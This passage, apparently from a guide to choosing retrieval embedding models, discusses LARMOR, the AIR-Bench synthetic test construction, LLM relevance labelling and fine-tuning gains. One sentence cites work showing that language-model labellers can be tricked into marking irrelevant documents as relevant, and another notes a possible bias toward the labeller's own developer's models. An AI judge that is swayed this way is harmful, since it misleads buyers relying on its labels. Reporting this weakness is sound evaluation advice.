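LARMOR is much better than the 2023 methods, but only slightly better than always choosing UAE, the leaderboard's top model. Its average lead is 0.57 points, with a standard error across datasets of about 0.85. LARMOR's choice was 7.6 points better on Natural Questions, and without that dataset the two strategies score about the same. The comparison is a little unfair to LARMOR, because UAE's leaderboard average includes the datasets used in the test. But a buyer who tests models with 1,000 artificial queries and 100,000 automatic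 judgements may still choose one no better than the leaderboard's top model.

In the middle rows, labelling other documents as well, instead of counting only the source document as relevant, reduced the regret from 5.2 points to 3.1. The language model must also be able to write the right kind of query. On ArguAna, where the task is to find counter-arguments, the test chose a model 13.7 points below the best when the small model FLAN-T5 wrote the queries, but chose the best model when GPT-4 wrote them.

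*AIR-BENCH* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate process, which produced 69 retrieval datasets in 13 languages. For each document, a language model describes a person who might need it and the situation they are in, writes that person's query, and rewrites the query to avoid repeating the document's words. It also writes documents that look relevant but aren't. A language model then discards bad queries and, together with several rerankers, searches for relevant documents that have not yet been labelled.

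To check the process, they used it to write a new version of MS MARCO and ranked 17 systems on both versions. The two rankings had a rho of 0.82, and the same model came first on both. Without quality control, rho was 0.69. Among the top ten systems on the human-labelled version, it was 0.62. Like public benchmarks, machine-written tests thus separate good systems from bad ones more reliably than they rank the good ones.

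A buyer's own test might agree less well with human labels. Chen and colleagues started from passages that people had marked as good answers, while a buyer would start from random documents, some of which nobody would search for. An individual model's rank can also change a lot between the two versions of a test. BGE-M3, which some of the same researchers developed, ranked 14th on the human-labelled version and sixth on the version with machine-written queries. It ranked third without quality control, so the extra labels can't explain the rise, but the style of the machine-written queries might.

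New tests of this kind can reveal when training has inflated a model's scores on older tests. Of two versions of bge-en-icl, the one trained on more data from sources related to MTEB and BEIR scored 2.1 points higher on BEIR but 0.9 points lower on AIR-Bench's English question-answering datasets. Choosing a model by its BEIR score would still have worked well overall. NV-Embed-v2, which scored highest on BEIR among the 15 systems compared, was 1.1 points behind the best system on those question-answering datasets and ranked first at finding passages in long documents.

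Models also ranked in much the same order on SHELF's machine-written documents as on real books and catalogue records. But using a language model may give an advantage to embedding models from the same developer, as may have happened with Gemini in the Canadian legal test, so it's sensible to use a language model from a company that sells none of the candidates.

When real queries exist and only the labels are missing, a language model can do the labelling. A person should check a sample of the labels, but percentage agreement can mislead. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) tested a language model on a collection with 311,410 human labels, of which fewer than 6% were "relevant" or "highly relevant". A labeller that rejected every document in that collection would agree with people more than 94% of the time. Kappa, or a separate count of errors on relevant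 documents, avoids this problem. Language models can also be tricked into accepting irrelevant documents (*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, 2025), which matters most where authors gain from a high rank, as in product listings.

### Switching models or fine-tuning

If the best candidate is not good enough, the alternatives are to switch to a stronger model or to train a model further (fine-tuning) on one's own data. Both require encoding every document again. The same test is enough to evaluate a stronger model, but fine-tuning also requires training examples, which must not include the test queries.

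Chen and colleagues measured how much a small amount of fine-tuning improves a model. They trained mContriever, an older multilingual model, for 50 to 100 steps of 64 examples each and tested it on AIR-Bench.

| Test data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law | 5.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| French law | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| English finance | 39.5 | 41.3 | 1.8 |
| Chinese healthcare | 14.6 | 17.4 | 2.8 |
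| Arabic Wikipedia | 38.2 | 43.5 | 5.3 |
| Hindi web pages | 19.1 | 30.1 | 11.0 |

Switching models can gain more than most of these. On AIR-Bench's English question-answering datasets, the best model with fewer than a billion parameters averaged 46.3 and the best one with about seven billion averaged 54.5, a difference of 8.2 points. But the best and worst of the nine large models differed by only 4.7 points. Someone with an old or small model should try switching first. Someone who already uses a strong model has less to gain from another switch, so fine-tuning becomes relatively more attractive. Fin-E5, for example, gained 2.9 points over the strong general model it was based on.

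Fine-tuning helps most when the task differs from ordinary search. On job-market text, UWE, which was fine-tuned from MPNet, outscored MPNet by more than twice as much as the far larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B did. But the gains may not extend to other text, as MedTE's lower scores on research abstracts showed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model much worse or change which model is best, as it did on British case law, so it makes sense to fine-tune two or three candidates of different kinds and compare them with their original versions. The buyer should use a separate set of queries to decide when to stop training, and use the unseen part of the test only for the final comparison.
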